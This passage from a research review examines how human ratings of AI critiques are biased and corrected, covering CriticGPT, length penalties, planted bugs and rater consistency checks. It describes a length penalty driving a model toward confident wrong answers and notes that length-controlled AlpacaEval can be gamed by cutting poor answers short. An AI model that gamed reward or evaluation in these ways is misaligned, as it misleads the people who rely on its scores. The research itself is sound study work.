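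The drop could have causes other than noise. As the paper points out, many unaltered answers have no serious flaw, so critiques of them include fewer examples of a critic finding one. Contractors may also fail to notice what a critique has missed. The evidence for the drop comes from GPT-4, which replaced the human raters in this test. The drop was large enough that the team didn't collect human ratings to confirm it.

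### Choosing answers by their critiques

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested whether rated critiques could provide a useful training signal, though they didn't use reinforcement learning. Their model wrote two, four or eight answers to a question and a critique of each. People judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and the team kept the answer with the least damaging critique. People then compared that answer with an ordinary one from the same model.

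The best of four answers was consistently better than the best of two. The best of eight may have been worse than the best of four, although the results were noisy. In the invented example about length, quality always rises with more candidates, so a real decline would need another explanation.

Perhaps some bad answers have flaws that the critic can't explain. Suppose 5% of answers are like this, and they always look best because nobody sees a valid complaint about them. The chance that at least one is among the candidates, and therefore wins, is 10% with two answers, 19% with four and 34% with eight. The best of the other answers also improves with more candidates, but by less each time, so the average quality of the winning answer can eventually fall.

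The team also ran a test without human judges, using pairs of one honest answer and one deliberately misleading one. The critic wrote several critiques of each answer, and a model trained on people's yes-or-no ratings scored how helpful each critique was. The answer whose top critique scored lower counted as the better one. Generating more critiques made this method more accurate, but its accuracy seemed to level off below that of a model that simply predicted whether people would find any flaw in an answer.

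Saunders and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness model may have favoured nitpicks over severe flaws. In one randomly chosen sample from the paper, all five critiques of a summary about human rights concern the misspelled word "principals", and three correctly say it should be "principles". The model gave one of these three a helpfulness score of 0.73, but in another sample it gave only 0.51 to the complaint that an answer contained a lot of unnecessary information. The labeller marked both critiques as helpful, and a yes-or-no rating can't show that one matters more than the other.

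The predicted ratings were still useful. When the critic revised its answers using critiques, choosing the critique with the highest predicted helpfulness seemed to produce better revisions, and choosing from more critiques helped further. These results were also noisy, and choosing among revisions made without any critique may have worked even better.

### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

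Correcting a reward for one bias can push training towards another, a problem that Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call "reward bias substitution". In *Reward Bias Substitution*, they show that this can happen when a length bias is corrected by subtracting a penalty for every extra word from the reward. Their experiment concerns a model's answers in general, not critiques.

They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to score well with a larger reward model, minus a penalty for length:

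$$\text{reward} = \text{reward model score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They set *λ* to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times with each value. These are the averages:

| | No penalty | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
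| Stated confidence in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But with the larger penalty, the model got far more trivia questions wrong while stating higher confidence in its answers. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without a penalty had left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these problems.

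Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence of harm. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, but 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The team also didn't check whether the trained model earned more of its reward by sounding confident. The experiment used only one model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

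The invented example can show how substitution might work. Suppose that raters also add 0.3 points for each standard deviation of confidence, and that longer critiques tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5). These are the gains from choosing the best of 16 critiques:

| | Quality | Length | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 1.62 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Length bias removed | 1.69 | −0.25 | 0.51 |

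Raters preferred confident critiques, but they also preferred longer ones, which hedged more, so their preference for length mostly hid their preference for confidence. Removing the length bias improves quality slightly and makes the chosen critiques much more confident.

Standard tests can miss a correction that has gone too far or substituted another bias, because they score a fixed collection of texts, while a trained model writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed collection can always tell such a correction from a successful one, even if the testers know the true quality of every text. Developers also have to measure what the model writes after training, including how long and confident the text is and how much it tends to flatter users. The team surveyed 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough to establish that the correction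 had succeeded.

One published correction for length bias cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across a whole collection of answers. But a system that picks the best answer compares answers to the same question. In those comparisons, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

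Nobody seems to have tested for substitution in a critic. If a length penalty led a critic to write "this will crash" instead of "this might crash if the list is empty", its critiques would be shorter but its false complaints could be harder to catch. The instruction to favour concise critiques could have a similar effect. McAleese and colleagues didn't measure whether CriticGPT sounded more certain after training.

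### Critics since CriticGPT

Few recent critics seem to have been trained on helpfulness ratings the way CriticGPT was. Researchers more often reward a critic when its feedback leads to a better answer. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), for example, describes a critic that is rewarded when a second model uses its critique to write an answer that is preferred to the original. In *ProCrit* (2026), which is about detecting sarcasm, the critic is rewarded for scoring correct answers above incorrect ones and for feedback that leads to a better revision.

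Rewarding a critic based on a second model's answers avoids relying on a rater's impression of the critique, but it can distort training in other ways. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that using only this kind of reward on maths problems could make a critic too conservative, so that it encouraged the second model to keep its answers unchanged. Other versions became too aggressive and corrected more wrong answers, but at greater risk of making right answers wrong.

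*EnGRICH* (2026) extracts criteria from human-written critiques and uses them to train a reward model that writes its own critique before giving a verdict. The criteria help to reward good reasoning as well as a correct verdict, and they can be applied to examples that have no human critique. People supply the standards in this method, but they don't rate the resulting critiques. GPT-5.5 rated them in the study's own tests of critique quality.

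## Which ways of collecting ratings make them more accurate?

Developers who still want people's ratings can give raters more information or try to remove a bias from the ratings afterwards. These methods all have drawbacks, and researchers have tested few of them on critiques.

### Planting a flaw

In the CriticGPT study, McAleese and colleagues tried to make ratings more accurate mainly by making sure the rater knew of at least one real bug. One reason they give is that style affects which critique people prefer, so a win rate can overstate how good a critic is.

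The team asked contractors to do the following:

1. Edit a program written by ChatGPT so that it contains one or more subtle bugs.
2. Describe each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. Get three critiques of the altered program from a critic model, and check that at least one of them misses the bug.
4. Rate a new set of critiques, with a separate answer for each planted bug about whether the critique mentions it.

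The team didn't strictly enforce the third step, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both critics and researchers. The step removes easy bugs by keeping only those that a critic misses at least once in three attempts. If a critic catches a bug with probability *c*, the bug passes with probability 1 − *c*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 88% of the time, compared with 27% for one it catches 90% of the time and 3% for one it catches 99% of the time.

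This check also makes the critic that contractors used for it look worse. Suppose a critic has a 90% chance of catching each bug in one half of the set and a 30% chance of catching each bug in the other half, for an average of 60%. The check removes most of the first half, and the critic catches only 43% of the remaining bugs on average. The average would fall less for a critic with different weaknesses. Contractors checked many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early CriticGPT, so the check may have distorted comparisons between models. It can't explain why the models caught more planted bugs than people did, because it selected bugs that were hard for models.

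Planted bugs could also leave traces of editing that a critic might learn to recognise. To test this, the team trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models did poorly at this, so the edits left no obvious traces.

The main drawback is that planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own. CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues suggest training a model to insert more typical bugs, but didn't try it.

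They did use natural errors in some tests, each described by the contractor who first noticed it. These errors are more realistic, but the collection leaves out errors that people miss, which are the main reason for having a critic.

A reference flaw also doesn't help a rater judge complaints about anything else. To measure how well raters judge those other complaints, researchers could add a complaint they know to be false to some critiques and count how many raters accept it. Wu and Aji did something similar with ordinary model answers in *Style Over Substance*. They gave crowdworkers and experts answers with deliberate errors and reported a bias in how people rated the factually wrong ones.

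### Rating one complaint at a time

Rating each complaint separately keeps raters from approving a whole critique because of one good point. It also removes most of the benefit of filler, such as a repeated summary or a polite introduction, because filler isn't a complaint and gets no rating.

The work is slow, however. The 45 scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues spent 469 hours rating 2,960 complaints, 908 of which got a second rating. That is about seven minutes per rating, including time spent reading the paper. It is also 4.3 hours for each of the 109 completed sets of ratings, more than the study's reported average of three hours per paper. Recruiting the scientists also took effort. The researchers wrote to candidates individually, offered each a list of ten papers, and allowed at least a month for the work.

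Even seven minutes may not be enough, since Trębacz needed an hour to confirm some comments on her own code. Raters who must answer a separate question about each complaint can still lack the time or knowledge to answer correctly.

Someone also has to divide the critique into complaints, which Kim and colleagues did by hand for the human reviews. One long complaint with three parts would get a single rating, and it would fail the question about correctness if any part was wrong. If only one part was wrong, the other two could pass if the critic wrote them as separate complaints.

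The study can't show whether this method is more accurate than an overall rating, because nobody knew in advance which complaints were correct. A direct test would use critiques whose complaints were already known to be true or false. Half of the raters would judge each complaint, the other half would judge the whole critique, and researchers would compare how often each group preferred the more accurate critic.

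### Comparing instead of scoring

People often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 lawyers who had a median of ten years' experience. The lawyers judged legal documents, not critiques. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the documents for 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a court brief or summarising a contract.

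The researchers told the model to write at one of three levels, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. They could then check whether the lawyers' judgements matched the intended order. For some tasks, a lawyer scored each document against a rubric of criteria that legal experts had written for that task. For others, the lawyer saw two documents at a time and chose the better one.

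| | Rubric | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Document from the higher level came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 if the order is exactly as intended and averages 0 if the order is random. It makes the comparisons look almost perfect because it pools the lawyers' judgements of each task. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels in each task. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time.

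Pooling improved the accuracy of rubric scores much less. In about three quarters of cases, documents from different levels earned the same number of points on a given criterion. If a rubric doesn't cover what makes one document better than another, pooling more scores from it won't reveal the difference. Different rubrics might have done better.

### What happened when the lengths were reversed

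In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the document from the higher level was longer, so a lawyer who always chose the longer document would have scored almost perfectly.

To find out how much this mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept the excellent document but had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For example, a 700-word document paired with a 1,000-word one became about 1,300 words. The lawyers had preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of the original pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

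A simple model splits the lawyers' original preference into a part that goes with length, *L*, and a part that comes from everything else, *Q*:

$$\text{before} = 50\% + Q + L \qquad\qquad \text{after} = 50\% + Q - L$$

Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for *L* and 7.0 for *Q*. About 66% of the excellent documents' lead over chance was therefore associated with their length, with a confidence interval of about 43% to 94%. The model predicts that lawyers would have preferred the excellent document 57% of the time if the documents had been equally long.

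That is not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. The two figures cover different pairs, and the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with reversed lengths, so it is unclear how much of comparison's advantage would remain. The 66% isn't a pure measure of bias either, because a longer legal document may contain more useful analysis, and the new versions may have differed from the old ones in more than length.

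The most senior lawyers, with at least 20 years' experience, chose the document from the higher level in only 55.7% of comparisons. They may have been less impressed by length, or may have disagreed with the researchers about what makes a legal document excellent.

Only part of this result is likely to carry over to critiques. Comparison should still cancel out differences in how strict raters are. But the three levels of legal document differed in depth and completeness, and the researchers didn't plant false statements in any of them. A critique can fail because its complaint is false, and a second critique helps the rater notice this only if the two contradict each other. Speed may not be an advantage either, because a rater who chooses between two critiques in two minutes probably hasn't checked either one. A rubric may work better for critiques than for legal documents, because it could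 ask factual questions, such as whether the program crashes.

### Correcting for length

Researchers can also try to remove the effect of length after people have voted. They add a length term to the formula that predicts which of two texts a rater will prefer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma d)}}$$

Here *r* is the strength of each critic, and *d* is how much longer A's critique is than B's, in standard deviations. The software estimates the strengths and *γ* together from all the votes. If *γ* is 0.3, an extra standard deviation of length multiplies the odds of winning by *e*^0.3, or 1.35. Between two critiques from equally strong critics, the longer one would then win 57% of the time. Setting *d* to zero gives the predicted result for critiques of equal length.

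This kind of correction is now routine for ratings of ordinary answers. Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of model answers, has used it for the default view of its leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). It adjusts for length, headings, list items and bold text. Arena's own analysis, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, found that length had the largest effect of the four.

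*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied a similar correction to an AI judge. This raised the correlation between the judge's results and Arena's human-vote rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction also made it possible for a cheater to gain 8.5 points by cutting poor answers short.

Like the earlier simple correlations, *γ* reflects the useful content that comes with length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides an answer's quality into a part that doesn't depend on length, such as trustworthiness, and the amount of information, which does. A length correction can therefore remove credit for information as well as filler.

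Suppose critic A finds more real bugs than critic B, which makes its critiques typically one standard deviation longer. Raters care only about the bugs, and A's uncorrected lead in strength is 0.6, so A wins 65% of comparisons. Longer critiques from the same critic also tend to report more real bugs, so the software estimates *γ* at 0.4. The correction reduces A's lead to 0.2 and its win rate to 55%, even though the raters had no length bias. If the raters had instead been rewarding filler, the votes could have been identical, and 55% would be the right answer.

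For this reason, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies the method to votes from a French website, warns against treating a corrected score as a measure of skill alone.

Researchers can make the correction fairer to long critiques in two ways. If experts have already rated each complaint, researchers can add the number of correct and important complaints to the formula, so that *γ* mostly reflects the remaining words. They can also take the size of the bias from an experiment. In the padding trial by Goldberg and colleagues, filler added a little over a tenth of a point per 100 words, so the correction would subtract about 0.2 points from a review with 200 extra words. That estimate comes from ten human-written reviews, and raters of model-written critiques might react differently.

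Tone can be corrected for in the same way. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, to the correction. According to the post, a positive tone may go together with a better answer, so correcting for tone could also remove real differences in quality. Sentiment also differs from confidence, since a critic can be calm and certain about a bug that doesn't exist.

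### Checking the raters

In the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues hid the source of each critique from raters, asked them to give written reasons for their ratings, had the ratings checked a second time, and ran a chat channel for questions about the instructions. They didn't test these measures separately, so the effect of each one is unknown.

Hiding the source of a critique keeps it from influencing the rating only if the text doesn't reveal it. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the form labelled which reviewers were AI. Removing the labels would have achieved little, because every AI complaint was laid out as a claim, quotations and comments, while the human ones were ordinary paragraphs.

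Written reasons make second checks more useful, because a checker can verify a statement that the program works on a copy of the list but can't do much with a score of 5. Spot checks are better at finding careless people than individual mistakes. At the CriticGPT project's median checking rate of 14%, any single careless rating would probably go unchecked, but a contractor who was careless every time would have a 78% chance of being checked at least once within ten tasks.

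An "unsure" option lets raters say that they can't tell whether a complaint is true, but how the answer is used matters just as much. On the CriticGPT form, "I'm unsure" ranks between the two definite answers in a comparison. The reward model was trained on answers to the question about overall quality, which has no "unsure" option.

Using several raters per critique reduces random error (based on the reliability figures above), but it isn't always the best use of a budget. Suppose a team can afford 300 ratings and wants to know a critic's average score. Based on the error estimates from the NeurIPS reviews, the standard error would be about 30% larger with 100 critiques rated three times each than with 300 critiques rated once each, assuming a different person gives each rating. Several raters per critique are more useful when the verdict on each critique matters, for example when a team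 wants to choose which critiques to show people.

Researchers can also ask the same person the same question twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings reflect no real preference, because people answer even when they have no opinion. They looked at two collections of ratings of chatbot answers and of potentially harmful requests. One person had rated the same polite reply to a greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time in one collection and 36% of the time in the other.

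In the collection about harmful requests, less consistent raters tended to see less harm, so their inconsistencies didn't cancel out. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The new verdicts may not have been better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that raters' backgrounds and attitudes hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a team can't use these to screen people in advance.

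Repeating every question would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that repeating a small set is useful. A team could show raters some critiques again a week later, change their order, or reword a complaint without changing its meaning. If a rater accepts "this will crash" but rejects "this crashes", their answers are probably weak evidence about the bug.

Consistency checks can't detect a stable bias, however. A rater who always prefers the longer critique will pass every check, and so will one who takes "helpful" to mean "thorough" when the researchers meant "accurate". To find such raters, researchers need to have them rate critiques whose accuracy is already known.

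### Matching remedies to biases

The simplest remedy for biases that come from who does the rating is to use a different rater. For cases where only authors have rated the reviews of their papers, Goldberg and colleagues point to an earlier algorithm designed to correct those ratings. The table lists the main biases and errors with the remedies researchers have tried.

| Bias or error | Remedy, and what researchers tried it on | Tested on critiques? |
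|---|---|---|
| Preference for length | Length term in the preference model (votes on ordinary answers) | Untested |
| Preference for long lists of complaints | Separate rating of each complaint (human and AI reviews of papers) | In use, but without a test of whether it is more accurate than overall ratings |
| Trust in a confident tone | None for confidence; correction for sentiment (votes on ordinary answers) | Untested |
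| Failure to notice what a critique missed | Planted flaws with a description (critiques of code) | Yes; raters agreed more, though the planted bugs were also more severe |
| Acceptance of false complaints | Planted errors in the rated text (ordinary answers) | Untested |
| Authors' preference for favourable reviews | Ratings from other people (human-written reviews) | Untested on model-written critiques |
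| Raters' preference for their own critiques | Independent raters (critiques of code) | Yes; independent ratings were typically lower |
| Reactions to an AI or human label | No label (comments on news articles) | In use, but its effect on ratings is unmeasured |
| Differences in strictness | Side-by-side comparison (AI-written legal documents) | In use, but without a test against rubrics |
| Careless or unstable answers | Repeated questions (chatbot answers and harmful requests) | Untested |
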